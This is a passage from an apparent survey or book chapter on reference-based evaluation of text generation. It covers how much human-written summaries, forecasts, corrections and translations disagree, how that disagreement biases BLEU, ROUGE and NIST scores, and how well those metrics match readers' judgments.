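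The group's prototype program can summarise the same data differently depending on the level of detail. Like SumTime, it fits straight lines to the data, and the user sets a limit on how far a line may deviate from the data points. With the limit at 10, the program reported a stable period, a rise to 41 and a fall to 34. With the limit at 30, it reported only that the pressure was stable around 30 for the whole three hours. The researchers planned to ask doctors which settings gave useful summaries. A doctor writing a summary also has to choose a level of detail, but without a numerical setting, and the trace does not determine which level is right.

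### Summaries of the same documents

Document summarisation has much better data on this kind of selection, because researchers have often asked several people to summarise the same text. These writers start from text instead of numbers, but they still have to decide what matters.

The earliest figures come from a task where people select sentences from a text, so wording can't vary. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, found that people's choices agreed more than chance would predict but varied much more than those of simple programs that counted frequent words. According to Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, six people in that study each picked 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles, and all six agreed on an average of only 1.6 sentences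 per article. When people repeated the task, they agreed with their own earlier choices only 55% of the time.

The figure of 1.6 exaggerates the disagreement about content, because it counts only sentences that all six people chose, and two different sentences in an article can make the same point. The 55% figure does not depend on other people's choices, and it is stronger evidence against treating one person's selection as the answer. In a companion paper, *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, Resnick (1961) suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences.

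Later evidence comes from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of evaluations of summarisation programs that NIST launched in 2001, with human summaries as the references. For the first evaluation, three people independently summarised each of 30 sets of about ten news documents. In *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, Harman and Over compared two of the three summaries for 20 of the sets. They divided the number of different words that both summaries used by the number that either used. The average was 0.151 for 50-word summaries and 0.197 for 200-word summaries. At the lower rate, two summaries with 40 different words each would share only ten or eleven, counting words such as "the" and "of". In 14 of the 20 sets, the 50-word summaries had no run of three words in common.

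The pair of summaries with the most overlap covered the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Both writers reported the accident and the cleanup, but one mentioned the criminal charges against Exxon, while the other gave the cost of the cleanup and the length of beach that stayed oily. They also gave different amounts of spilled oil, 8.4 million and 11.3 million gallons. The pair with the least overlap covered crashes of US military aircraft. One writer made general remarks about how often crashes happen and how the press reports them, while the other listed how many of each type of aircraft were lost each year. Both approaches are reasonable answers to a request for a general summary.

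Passonneau and Nenkova reproduce four summaries from the 2003 evaluation that show the same mixture of agreement and difference. All four writers reported that Philippine Airlines owed about $2 billion and had stopped flying for about two weeks. Three mentioned the pilots' strike, two mentioned possible investment by the airline Cathay Pacific, and only one mentioned the layoff of 5,000 workers. Passonneau and Nenkova used such counts to develop the pyramid method, a way of scoring summaries that gives more weight to facts that more writers include.

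For the 2003 evaluation, NIST tried to make the summaries more alike by giving the writers a narrower task. In one version, four people summarised each of 30 document sets with a particular question in mind. Average word overlap was 0.200, about the same as for the 200-word general summaries two years earlier. The documents and summary lengths were different, so this is not a clean test, but it gives no sign that a shared question led writers to choose more of the same words.

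Two summaries can share few words and still cover the same content. To separate differences in wording from differences in content, Harman and Over used scores from human assessors. An assessor marked how much of the content of each clause in a reference summary appeared in the summary under evaluation, then did the same with a reference by another writer. For 50-word summaries, changing the reference changed the score by an average of 0.437 points on a scale of 0 to 4, nearly half of the higher score. These differences were no larger for document sets where the two references shared few words. Harman and Over suspect that the assessors could see past differences in wording, and that the gaps in the scores came from differences in content.

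Some of the gap must come from the assessors. When Harman and Over had different assessors use the same reference in 2002, the highest and lowest of three scores for a 50-word summary differed by 47.6%. Judging how much meaning two texts share is evidently about as hard to do consistently as writing the reference.

Harman and Over also found that most of this variation averaged out when they compared whole programs. In 2001, the scores of 12 programs under the two sets of references had a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement). In 2003, with 30 document sets and four people who each judged against references they had written, the correlations between pairs of people ranged from 0.79 to 0.90. The ranking of the programs stayed mostly the same. This is the best argument in these studies for continuing to use human references despite the disagreement. But it applies only to averages,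 since Harman and Over warn that scores for individual document sets are unreliable, and they call their experiments too small to be conclusive. The assessors were also reading for meaning, which n-gram metrics do not measure.

### Counting facts instead of words

Writers should disagree less when summarising a single article than a set of ten. In *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, Hans van Halteren and Simone Teufel tested this with one BBC report of about 600 words on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. They asked people to summarise it in about 100 words of their own. They kept 50 summaries, 40 by Dutch students and ten by researchers who were native or near-native speakers of English.

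Factoid analysis compares the content of summaries, regardless of wording, by breaking them into small pieces of information called factoids. If two pieces of information always occur together in the summaries, they count as one factoid, and if any summary contains only one of them, they count as two. "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five factoids: there was an arrest, the police made it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male. "Was murdered" and "was shot dead" share the factoids that there was an attack and that the victim died, but "was shot dead" adds that the attacker used a gun.

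People can apply this method fairly consistently. *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, a follow-up by Teufel and van Halteren, measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When two annotators marked which summaries contained each factoid on a shared list, kappa was 0.86 for the Fortuyn article and 0.87 for a second article. Agreement on drawing up the list was lower, with a kappa of 0.70, which rose to 0.81 after the annotators corrected their own slips. The annotators' disagreements are therefore too small to account for the differences between the summaries.

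Those differences were large. Each summary contained between 32 and 55 factoids, but the 50 together contained 256. Van Halteren and Teufel built summaries out of the factoids that a given share of the writers had included:

| Share of writers who included each factoid | Number of factoids | Length of the resulting summary |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 words |
| At least 90% | 5 | 6 words |
| At least 75% | 11 | 20 words |
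| At least 50% | 19 | 47 words |
| At least 30% | 45 | 104 words |

Van Halteren and Teufel's three-word summary is "Fortuyn was murdered", but to fill the 100 words they had asked for, they had to include facts that up to 70% of the writers had left out. They found no clear groups of writers who shared a point of view, so the variation does not seem to come from a few approaches that an evaluator could treat separately. The writers weren't choosing at random, though, because some facts were much more popular than others.

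The writers in this collection also made errors. Of the 256 factoids, 87 were not in the article. Some came from the writers' own knowledge or opinions and others from misreading, such as the false statement that police had arrested the suspect at the scene. Most of the writers were students working in a second language, so professionals might make fewer such additions. The number of factoids was still growing at the last summary, so even 50 references would not cover everything that another writer might include.

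### How many summaries make a stable consensus

A gold standard should at least give similar results when someone else writes it in the same way. Van Halteren and Teufel tested this by treating their human summaries as if 50 programs had written them. They ranked the summaries by how well their factoids matched those in one person's summary, ranked them again using another person's, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. Across pairs of writers, the correlation averaged 0.20, and for some pairs it was negative.

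They then replaced the single summary with a consensus of several. They drew two random samples of summaries from the collection, with repeats allowed, built a consensus from each, and compared the rankings that resulted. They did this many times for each sample size. Teufel and van Halteren ran a similar test on an article about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, for which they had 20 human summaries and 16 by programs. The average correlations for the two articles are rather different:

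| | Fortuyn article | Kuwait article |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with one summary as the standard | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with samples of ten summaries | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Summaries needed for a correlation of 0.80 | 45 | 11 |
| Summaries needed for a correlation of 0.90 | 95 | 19 |

The writers' skill explains part of the gap. When van Halteren and Teufel used only the ten researchers' summaries of the Fortuyn article, samples of ten gave a correlation of 0.74, whereas groups of ten students gave between 0.55 and 0.63. From this they estimated that 30 to 40 summaries by competent writers would give a stable ranking. They lowered the estimate to between 20 and 30 after the Kuwait experiment, which ranked different texts and used a new scoring method that weighted each factoid by the number of writers who included it. The estimates are rough because they rest on only two articles, but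 both are far above the one or two references that evaluations commonly use.

Most data-to-text projects cannot collect that many reference texts for each input. A neonatal summary takes several hours to write, so 20 summaries of a single case would take more than a working week. Van Halteren and Teufel suggested that using fewer summaries for each text, but many more texts, might make the differences cancel out. Harman and Over's results support this for ranking programs. But averages don't show a developer which important event a program missed in a particular case. Teufel and van Halteren thought such feedback would need around 20 to 30 summaries, about as many as are needed to rank individual texts stably.

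Counting shared words takes less work than comparing factoids, but it was not an adequate substitute. Van Halteren and Teufel made a second standard for the Fortuyn article from the 103 words that occurred in at least 11 of the 50 summaries. Ranking the summaries by these words and by factoids gave a correlation of only 0.45. One summary ranked 42nd by factoids and fourth by words.

### Whether readers would notice the difference

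A standard built from popular choices measures a fact's importance by how many writers include it. In the Kuwait experiment, most of the human summaries with very low scores were unusually short or took a different angle on the story. A short summary may well leave out something a reader needs, but an unusual angle might suit some readers better than the common one. The factoid counts cannot distinguish these cases, because no one asked readers to use the summaries.

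The same is true of the turbine descriptions and the sentence selections. Agreement on the selections may be low because, as Resnick suggested, an article has many equally representative sets of sentences. Some of the choices may also have been careless, which would also explain why people so often disagreed with their own earlier selections. Harman and Over wrote that researchers still needed to find out why human summaries vary and what this implies for people who use automatic ones.

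The STOP project came closest to testing experts' versions on readers. Its experts disagreed about style. One thought letters should always use short sentences and simple words, while another thought more complex sentences could sometimes make a letter friendlier. The team gave both experts the same computer-generated leaflet to revise and showed the results to 20 smokers. Eight preferred the easy version, nine preferred the friendly one, and three thought they were the same, so either version would have been a fair reference for about half of these readers. Reiter and colleagues concluded that it might be useful to vary the style from reader to reader, in which case no expert could supply a single best wording.

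In the other test, seven smokers compared the doctor's 1997 and 1999 letters. Five preferred the later letter, one preferred the earlier one, and one thought they were similar. The two texts this expert wrote from the same input were probably not equally good, although seven readers are too few to be sure.

Both tests measured preference, and a smoker can like a letter without acting on it. The STOP clinical trial counted how many people quit but did not compare different experts' versions.

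## How disagreement between writers becomes error in a score

The three meteorologists who reworded the forecast for 5 October 2000 also wrote forecasts from scratch for 14 other days, including 6 October. Reiter and Belz gave them the raw wind data but not the forecasts that had gone out to clients. SumTime generated forecasts from the same data, this time selecting the content as well as the wording.

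### Four forecasts for 6 October 2000

In the table, the meteorologists are A, B and C. Each column, read downwards, is a complete forecast.

| | A | B | C | SumTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening wind | N-NW 12-17 | NW-NNW 12-15 KNOTS | W-NNW 12-16 | NNW 12-17 |
| Next | DECREASING 10 OR LESS BY LATE AFTERNOON | DECREASING AND BACKING TO BE WSW 05-08 BY EVENING | BACKING AND EASING THROUGH LATE AFTERNOON / EARLY EVENING SW-SSW LESS THAN 10 | EASING 10 OR LESS BY MID AFTERNOON |
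| Next | AND BACKING SW LATER | AND VARIABLE LESS THAN 05 KNOTS BY MIDNIGHT | | THEN BACKING WSW BY LATE AFTERNOON |
| Next | | | | AND SSW BY MIDNIGHT |

All four describe a wind of roughly 12 to 17 knots that starts between west and north, drops to 10 knots or less and backs towards the south-west, but they divide this into different events. A reports a drop in speed, then a turn without a clear time. B combines the drop and the turn, and only B adds a final stage of variable wind below 5 knots. C describes one gradual change. SumTime reports the drop first, then the turn in two stages.

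Reiter and Belz print these forecasts without that day's data, so a reader can't tell whether any of them contains a mistake. But data can't determine how many events a steadily changing wind should be divided into. The professional who wrote for the client that day reported a single change over the whole period.

The overlap can be worked out by hand using BLEU's clipped counts, with every item between spaces treated as a word. SumTime's forecast has 19 words and 18 word pairs.

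| Reference | Words matched (of 19) | Word pairs matched (of 18) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 0.26 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| All three pooled | 13 | 7 | 0.28 |

BLEU is zero against B and against C because no three-word sequence matches, and one zero makes the product zero. Papineni and colleagues knew their formula was harsh in such cases but expected them to be very rare in a test set of reasonable size. Even so, the same forecast gets quite different scores depending on who wrote the reference.

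Some of the credit is accidental. Three of the six word pairs that SumTime shares with A come from "by late afternoon and", but A used "by late afternoon" for the drop in speed, and SumTime used it for the turn to the west-southwest. It also loses credit by accident, because a program that splits text only at spaces does not match SumTime's opening "NNW" with B's "NW-NNW".

The meteorologists' forecasts match one another even less than SumTime's matches A's. B's forecast has 19 word pairs and shares only one of them, "and backing", with A's. A and C also share one pair, as do B and C. If an evaluator scored B's forecast with A's as the only reference, it would do much worse than SumTime's.

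This happened on more than one day. The professional forecasts scored a BLEU of 0.951 against references that the three meteorologists had made by rewording them. The professional forecasts for those 14 days scored only 0.227 against references the meteorologists wrote independently. The two scores are for different days, but the type of forecast and the reference writers are the same. Nothing suggests that the professionals were much worse on the second set of days, so most of the drop must come from the meteorologists' freedom to choose different content and wording.

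### A score as a sum of four parts

A reference is one of many texts that a competent writer could have produced. Choshen and Abend (2018) formalize this for programs that correct learners' English in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*. In their model, each input has a set of valid outputs, each with some probability of being the one a person writes, and the references are random draws from that distribution.

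A simple model shows what this does to scores. Suppose a program's score on one input, against one reference, is

score = Q + B + h + e

Q is the quality of the program's texts, which the evaluator wants to measure. B is the average amount the program gains or loses depending on how closely its writing resembles that of a typical expert. h depends on who wrote the reference, and is positive if that person's habits resemble the program's. e covers anything else peculiar to the reference written that day. Real metrics are not simple sums (BLEU multiplies), but the model separates errors that shrink from errors that do not.

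If the test has n inputs with one reference each, and W writers share the work equally, the average score is Q + B plus a random error whose variance is

σₕ²/W + σₑ²/n

where σₕ and σₑ are the standard deviations of h and e. If σₑ is 0.2, for example, this part of the error has a standard deviation of about 0.05 over 14 days and 0.01 over 400 days. More days do nothing to reduce the part that comes from writers' habits. If forecaster F3 wrote every reference, a program that said "by late evening" for midnight would gain on every forecast that mentioned midnight, however many there were. Only more writers can reduce this.

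Adding more inputs or more writers does not reduce B. When an evaluator compares two programs, the expected difference between their scores is the difference in Q plus the difference in B. A large enough difference in B can put the worse program ahead, and a bigger test will then make the wrong result look more certain.

In *References Matter* (2025), researchers measured how much random error the choice of reference adds to rankings of programs that summarise documents. They drew one human summary of each document as the reference, ranked the programs by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. Under BLEU and ROUGE, the correlation between the rankings was very weak to moderate, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. This matters because most summarisation data sets supply a single reference, and ROUGE appeared in 79% of the recent summarisation papers that the researchers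 surveyed.

The three collections held 48, 100 and 489 documents. For two of them, the programs were only four large language models, which were probably close in quality. On the collection of 48, people gave the four models average relevance scores between 4.07 and 4.26 out of 5. A small random error can reorder programs that close together.

Scores varied more on individual documents. For each of the 100 news articles, the researchers scored every human summary against the others. On a version of ROUGE that counts single words, the highest and lowest scores differed by about 35 points out of 100 on average. The gap between the best and worst programs was less than 20 points. The researchers warn that these two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the reference sets differ.

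This experiment can't detect B, because B is the same in every draw. Rankings could agree perfectly from one set of references to another and still all favour the same wrong program.

### Why common choices score higher

The clearest source of systematic error is frequency. If a share p of writers choose a certain phrase, a program that always uses it will match a randomly chosen reference with probability p. With m references pooled, as in BLEU, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. Suppose that reference writers chose independently among three phrases for midnight at the rates in the forecast corpus, which has 837 uses of "later", 327 of "by late evening" and 184 of "by midnight". (Some uses of "later" refer to other times, so the figures are only an illustration.)

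| Phrase | Matches one reference | Matches at least one of 4 | Matches at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "later" | 62% | 98% | over 99% |
| "by late evening" | 24% | 67% | over 99% |
| "by midnight" | 14% | 44% | 95% |

SumTime's developers chose "by midnight" for the readers' sake, but the phrase lowers the program's score on most forecasts that mention midnight. Testing on ten thousand forecasts instead of ten would give a more precise estimate of the 14% but would not raise it.

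Belz and Reiter argue that more references counteract this only up to a point, because some variants will always be the most frequent and anything else will score worse. This is true for a metric that averages over the references, such as edit distance, because the average share of references with "by midnight" stays at 14%. BLEU pools the references, which closes the gap between "later" and "by midnight" with enough references, but the gap first widens from 48 percentage points with one reference to 54 with four.

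A program that varies its wording as the experts do would also score lower than one that always uses their most common phrase. If it used the three phrases at the same rates as the writers, it would match a single reference 46% of the time (the sum of the squared shares), compared with 62% for a program that always wrote "later".

Belz and Reiter saw this with a statistical generator that had learned from the corpus how often forecasters made each choice. In one mode it always took the most probable option, and in another it chose at random, weighted by probability. Its BLEU score was 0.61 in the first mode and 0.48 in the second. Their evidence is mixed on whether readers minded the variation, although they concluded that readers did not seem to. Lay readers rated the random mode slightly higher (0.71 against 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1), while experienced forecast readers preferred the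 most-probable mode (0.72 against 0.62).

In Belz and Reiter's study, every metric ranked the most-probable mode above SumTime, although both groups of readers rated SumTime highest. Belz and Reiter suggest frequency as one possible reason. Another is that the experts had a low opinion of the corpus forecasts.

### How many acceptable texts there are

The credit a good text loses depends on how many other good texts exist. Choshen and Abend estimated that number by asking crowd workers to correct 52 short sentences from learners' essays, collecting 50 corrections for each. They told the workers to change only what was ungrammatical. One sentence began "Other relatives may have the same possibilities", and workers replaced "possibilities" with words including "chance", "risk" and "likelihood".

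Fifty corrections can't include every valid one, so Choshen and Abend used a statistical method that geneticists had developed to estimate how many variants of a gene exist, including those nobody has seen yet. The estimate was 1,351 corrections per sentence on average, though each sentence had 15 words or fewer. They are very unevenly distributed:

| Corrections that people make at least | Average number per sentence | Share of all corrections people write |
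|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 1.35 | 37% |
| 1 time in 100 | 8.7 | 58% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 74 | 75% |
| Any | 1,351 | 100% |

The remaining quarter is spread over more than a thousand rare corrections. Other annotators judged even the rarest ones valid 78% of the time, so about a fifth may be wrong, and the figure of 1,351 is probably somewhat too high. For sentences rewritten in simpler English, the estimate was 2,636 versions, and those that people write at least once in a thousand times made up only 42% of the total.

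Choshen and Abend define coverage as the probability that a new human answer is already among the references. If a program's valid corrections are distributed like people's, and it earns a point only for matching a reference exactly, its expected score is

expected score = true accuracy × coverage

A longer test leaves the shortfall unchanged, because this formula doesn't include the number of test sentences. Even with 20 references per sentence, a perfect program would score only about 0.5. On the field's usual measure, which gives partial credit for individual edits, a perfect program would score 0.42 with the usual two references.

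Programs lose different proportions of their scores depending on how they behave, so an evaluator can't just rescale the results. Suppose a program estimates an 80% chance that a phrase is wrong and a 70% chance that it can supply a valid correction, and the references cover a quarter of the valid corrections. If it makes the correction, its chance of a point is 0.7 × 0.25, or about 18%. If it leaves the phrase alone, its chance is 20%, the chance that the phrase was already right. The program scores better by leaving the phrase alone, although it could probably have improved the text.

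Real programs do make fewer corrections than people. In the test set, a human corrector changed six words in 36 sentences, while no program changed that many in more than five. The programs made about 95% as many corrections as people to singular and plural nouns, where there is usually only one right answer, but only 15% as many to the choice of verb, where there are many. Choshen and Abend do not prove that scoring caused this, since verbs are also harder to correct. But when they picked the best-scoring answer from one program's list of candidates, using more references led to more changes, which supports their explanation. They also point out that if all programs under-correct equally, correlating scores with human rankings won't reveal the problem.

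Translators have far more freedom. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) had annotators type alternatives for short phrases and combine them into longer ones. In their example, a Spanish phrase for "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi", five ways to say "prime minister", two ways to attach "Italian", two forms of the name and three arrangements of name and title give 60 versions. For sentences that averaged 24 words, a typical annotator produced millions of translations in about two hours. Merging all the annotators' work gave a median of 21 billion translations per Arabic sentence and 26 billion per Chinese sentence.

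These totals are much larger than Choshen and Abend's, partly because the sentences were longer and partly because they count every combination the annotators allowed, including many that people would be unlikely to write and some that were ungrammatical. Even so, the sets did not include every translation that other professionals had produced independently. Turning one of those translations into the nearest text in the set took edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of these edits were for minor differences, such as an optional "the" or a variant spelling.

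A wind forecast probably has fewer acceptable wordings than a news sentence, because forecasts use only about 90 word forms apart from numbers and compass points. But forecasters also choose what to report, and each choice can be worded in several ways, whereas the corrections and translations all had to keep the meaning of a given sentence. Collecting more references will therefore cover only some of the acceptable texts. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) cites two translation studies in which extra references brought scores little closer to human judgments.

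### When the errors cancel

Papineni and colleagues expected chance differences in wording to cancel out in comparisons between systems, because BLEU treats every system alike. They tested this on three commercial translation programs and two human translators. For each of 40 news stories, they kept one of four reference translations, chosen at random, and BLEU ranked the five in the same order as it had with all four. They also split their 500 sentences into 20 blocks and compared each system with the next best one block by block. Every difference was statistically significant, even between the two best programs, whose BLEU scores averaged 0.081 and 0.090.

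Dreyer and Marcu's results also show random error largely averaging out over longer texts. They compared BLEU with the number of edits that people needed to correct each translation. With four references, the correlation for translations from Arabic rose from 0.68 on single sentences to 0.97 on documents of 64 sentences. For Chinese, it rose from 0.61 to 0.97. But on the Chinese sentences, BLEU ranked the five programs in a different order from the human measures. With only 82 sentences, some of that disagreement may be chance.

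Wei and Jia (2021) separated the two kinds of error on a larger scale in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*. For each pair of systems, they checked whether the one that people had rated higher also got the better score from a metric. They then resampled the data to estimate how often the metric would still be wrong with unlimited test sentences and no noise in the human ratings.

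| Metric and task | Wrong choices observed | Wrong choices with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, translation (1,324 pairs) | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| ROUGE, summarisation (136 pairs) | 29.6% | 29.4% |

Almost all the error is systematic, but some of it comes from other faults in metrics that count words, not from differences between writers. Wei and Jia also assume that the human ratings are right on average. In the translation data, raters judged each output by how well it expressed the meaning of a reference translation, so the ratings may share some of the reference's peculiarities.

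The best case for metrics is that human ratings vary a great deal, so a metric with a small systematic error can be more accurate than a small human study. On the translation data, BERTScore, a metric that compares words by meaning instead of spelling, was as accurate as 600 human judgments per system. Even a perfectly consistent judge would need to rate at least 10,000 translations to detect a one-point difference on a 100-point scale, so a metric may be the only affordable evidence when two systems are nearly equal.

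Under the model, the cancellation argument holds if the test has many inputs and several writers, and if the programs either gain or lose about equally from resembling the typical expert or differ so much in quality that any unequal effect doesn't matter. Papineni and colleagues' test met these conditions. The programs were all of one kind, and even the weaker of the two human translators scored twice as high as the best program.

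Two versions of a single program often meet these conditions too, so developers find metrics useful for checking daily changes. But sometimes a change replaces a common choice with a better one. If SumTime's developers had replaced "later" with "by midnight" and measured the effect with BLEU, the score would have fallen, and a larger test set would have made them more confident that the change was a mistake.

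## Whether scores against references agree with readers' judgments

A metric that favours common phrases could still be useful if readers also gave their highest ratings to the programs it scores highest. Researchers test this in validation studies. They score each of several programs with the metric, ask people to rate the same texts, and calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree. If the agreement is good, the metric can be used as a cheaper substitute for readers' ratings.

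Most studies measure agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient. If x is a program's metric score, y is its average rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across all the programs, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The result is 1 if the programs lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see how long the patients live. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) borrows its thresholds from this field, calling a correlation of 0.85 or more high and one between 0.70 and 0.85 medium. The German institute whose criteria it adapts essentially disregards substitute measures below the medium level. The usefulness of a high correlation with ratings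 also depends on the ratings themselves. Reiter and Belz point out that researchers know little about how well ratings predict whether a text does its job, which is what developers ultimately want to know.

### Five programs with the same content

In 2006, Belz and Reiter knew of no study that had validated reference metrics for NLG systems, so they ran one on wind forecasts. All five programs they tested took their content from that day's professionally written forecast, so only the wording differed. One was SumTime's wording component, and the other four were modes of their statistical generator. Besides the most-probable and weighted-random modes, the generator had one that picked the most likely version according to a model of word pairs and one that chose at random without weighting.

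Nine people with experience of reading forecasts for oil rigs and 21 people without it rated the texts from 0 to 5 for readability, clarity and general appropriateness. Two meteorologists supplied references by rewriting the professional forecasts. The table gives the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, along with scores from BLEU and from NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare n-grams.

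| Source of the text | Experienced readers | Other readers | NIST | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime's wording | 0.762 | 0.770 | 5.99 | 0.552 |
| Most probable option | 0.716 | 0.680 | 6.55 | 0.613 |
| Weighted random choice | 0.622 | 0.714 | 5.83 | 0.478 |
| Word-pair model | 0.536 | 0.650 | 5.59 | 0.519 |
| Unweighted random choice | 0.484 | 0.496 | 4.29 | 0.296 |
| Original forecasts | 0.644 | 0.736 | 8.26 | 0.877 |

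Across the five programs, NIST had a correlation of 0.83 with the experienced readers' ratings and 0.84 with the other readers'. BLEU reached 0.79 and 0.81, while ROUGE and edit distance stayed between 0.53 and 0.63. Belz and Reiter concluded that automatic evaluation, especially with NIST, had considerable potential.

The metrics were less reliable for the best programs, since they all ranked SumTime and the most-probable mode in the opposite order from the readers. The experienced readers also rated the original forecasts below both programs. The references were rewritten versions of those forecasts, so a program could gain little in metric score by improving on them.

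Reiter and Belz repeated the analysis in 2009 with references from a third meteorologist and a stricter statistical test. SumTime's lead over the most-probable mode was no longer significant with either group, so the disagreement at the top of the rankings may have been due to chance. NIST's correlations with the two groups' ratings were still 0.84 and 0.89 across the five programs. When they added the original forecasts to the comparison, these correlations fell to 0.53 and 0.69, and no metric correlated significantly with either group's ratings. The references were close copies of the original forecasts, which therefore scored far higher than the programs' output on every metric.

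Much of the agreement in 2006 came from one very bad program, the unweighted random mode. Without it, the published averages give NIST a correlation of 0.70 with the experienced readers and only 0.10 with the others. For BLEU the figures are 0.60 and −0.05. Four programs are too few for these figures to mean much on their own, but they explain the original ones. The program that chose at random got low scores from both the metrics and the readers, while their scores for the other four matched much less closely.

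### When programs also choose the content

In their second experiment, Reiter and Belz included programs that selected what to report. SumTime now worked directly from the wind data, as did a method based on the meteorologist's spreadsheet that Reiter and Belz carried out by hand. Five other sources of text took their content from the professional forecasts. The references were the texts for 14 days that the three meteorologists had written from scratch.

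Fourteen experienced forecast readers saw the data and rated each text for clarity and for accuracy on a seven-point scale. Each reader rated two texts from every source, so a generous reader raised every source's average equally. The 2006 study did not balance its experienced readers' ratings this way. One of them, whose average rating was 4.17 compared with the group's 3.06, happened to rate four texts from the most-probable mode and only one from SumTime.

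| Source of the text | Who chose the content | Accuracy | Clarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime | Program | 5.07 | 5.04 | 0.187 |
| Spreadsheet method | Program | 4.46 | 4.04 | 0.106 |
| Most probable option | Forecaster | 4.32 | 4.79 | 0.244 |
| Original forecasts | Forecaster | 4.11 | 4.50 | 0.227 |
| SumTime's wording | Forecaster | 3.96 | 4.61 | 0.281 |
| Weighted random choice | Forecaster | 3.89 | 4.54 | 0.221 |
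| Unweighted random choice | Forecaster | 3.79 | 3.64 | 0.162 |

Readers rated SumTime the most accurate, but it ranked fifth of seven by BLEU. The spreadsheet method ranked second for accuracy and last by BLEU. No metric correlated significantly with the accuracy ratings. All five correlations were negative, from −0.12 for NIST to −0.38 for ROUGE-2, with BLEU at −0.28.

The metrics did much better on clarity, at least among the five sources with the same content, where the correlations were 0.97 for edit distance, 0.96 for NIST and 0.86 for BLEU. Reiter and Belz also ran a check that did not rely on averaging ratings. They found three pairs of sources that differed significantly in clarity and four that did in accuracy. BLEU, NIST and edit distance each ordered all three clarity pairs correctly but only one of the four accuracy pairs.

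The two rows for SumTime make the cleanest comparison, because the same rules produced the wording in both. Readers rated accuracy 1.1 points higher when the program chose the content than when the forecaster did, a significant difference, but BLEU gave the higher score to the version with the forecaster's content. However, readers judged accuracy against the computer model's numbers. If a forecaster had reported a different wind because he expected the model to be wrong, his text would have looked inaccurate even if it was a better forecast.

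References are a poor guide to content for two reasons. Adding or leaving out an event changes a whole phrase, while a synonym usually changes one word, so a text that reasonably reports different events scores far lower than one that only words things differently. The metrics also don't compare the text with the data, so a wrong wind speed counts as one unmatched word, the same as writing "easing" for "decreasing".

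The spreadsheet method's text for 6 October 2000 shows how large the loss can be. It describes a wind that starts north-northwesterly at 13 to 18 knots, slows twice, turns twice, and almost disappears around midnight. The three meteorologists described broadly the same weather, but only five of the text's 23 words and one of its 22 word pairs count as matches against all three references together.

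In an earlier study of SumTime, when readers found one forecast easier to read and another more accurate, they considered the more accurate one better overall in 55% of cases and the easier one better in 18%. The metrics were better at measuring readability than accuracy, even though accuracy mattered more to these readers.

Stent, Marge and Singhai found a different pattern in computer-generated paraphrases, according to Reiter and Belz. The metrics correlated with how well a text preserved the meaning but not with its fluency. The only reference was the sentence the program had to paraphrase. Reiter and Belz suspect that the metrics mainly measured how little the program had changed, and that readers judged the less altered sentences more accurate. If so, the metrics agreed with readers about content in this study only because the reference contained exactly the content the program had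 to express.

### How little seven programs can prove

With seven programs, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant on the lenient one-tailed test that Reiter and Belz used, and with five programs it has to reach about 0.81. They tested five metrics without adjusting for the number of tests, and they acknowledge that none of their correlations would be significant on a stricter analysis. They believed the correlations were real but wanted larger experiments to confirm them. They warn that trying another metric takes almost no effort once the ratings exist, and that each one added makes a lucky result more likely.

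BLEU's correlation of −0.28 with accuracy is similarly uncertain. If the seven sources are typical of such systems, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.85 to 0.60. The experiment therefore can't establish that BLEU tends to give less accurate forecasts higher scores. But the whole interval is below 0.70, the lowest correlation acceptable under Reiter's thresholds.

Without the random generator, BLEU's correlation with clarity among the sources with the same content also falls, from 0.86 to 0.34, while its correlation with accuracy across all the sources goes from −0.28 to about −0.5. The evidence that BLEU tracks clarity therefore depends heavily on one program that nobody would use, but BLEU fails to track accuracy with or without that program.

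### Finding the right picture

*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008) compared 15 programs that generate referring expressions, which are descriptions that pick out one thing among several, and measured what readers did. For each scene of furniture or people, the programs chose which properties to mention so that a reader could tell the target from the other items. A simple converter turned every program's list of properties into words in the same way, so the descriptions differed only in content.

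Belz and Gatt ran two experiments, each with 30 participants and 2,250 trials, in which participants read a description and clicked on the picture they thought it meant. In one experiment, the description appeared before the pictures, so the researchers could time the reading and the search separately. The researchers compared the results with eight measures of similarity to human-written descriptions, including BLEU, NIST and ROUGE.

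The similarity measures mostly agreed with one another. For example, BLEU and a direct comparison of the chosen properties had a correlation of 0.89. But none of them predicted faster reading, faster identification or fewer errors. The only significant correlation with readers' performance was between higher NIST scores and slower reading (0.54). Readers were slowest at both reading and identification with the program that had the highest BLEU score. The program with the lowest BLEU score had the highest error rate, though, so being less like the human writers was not always better.

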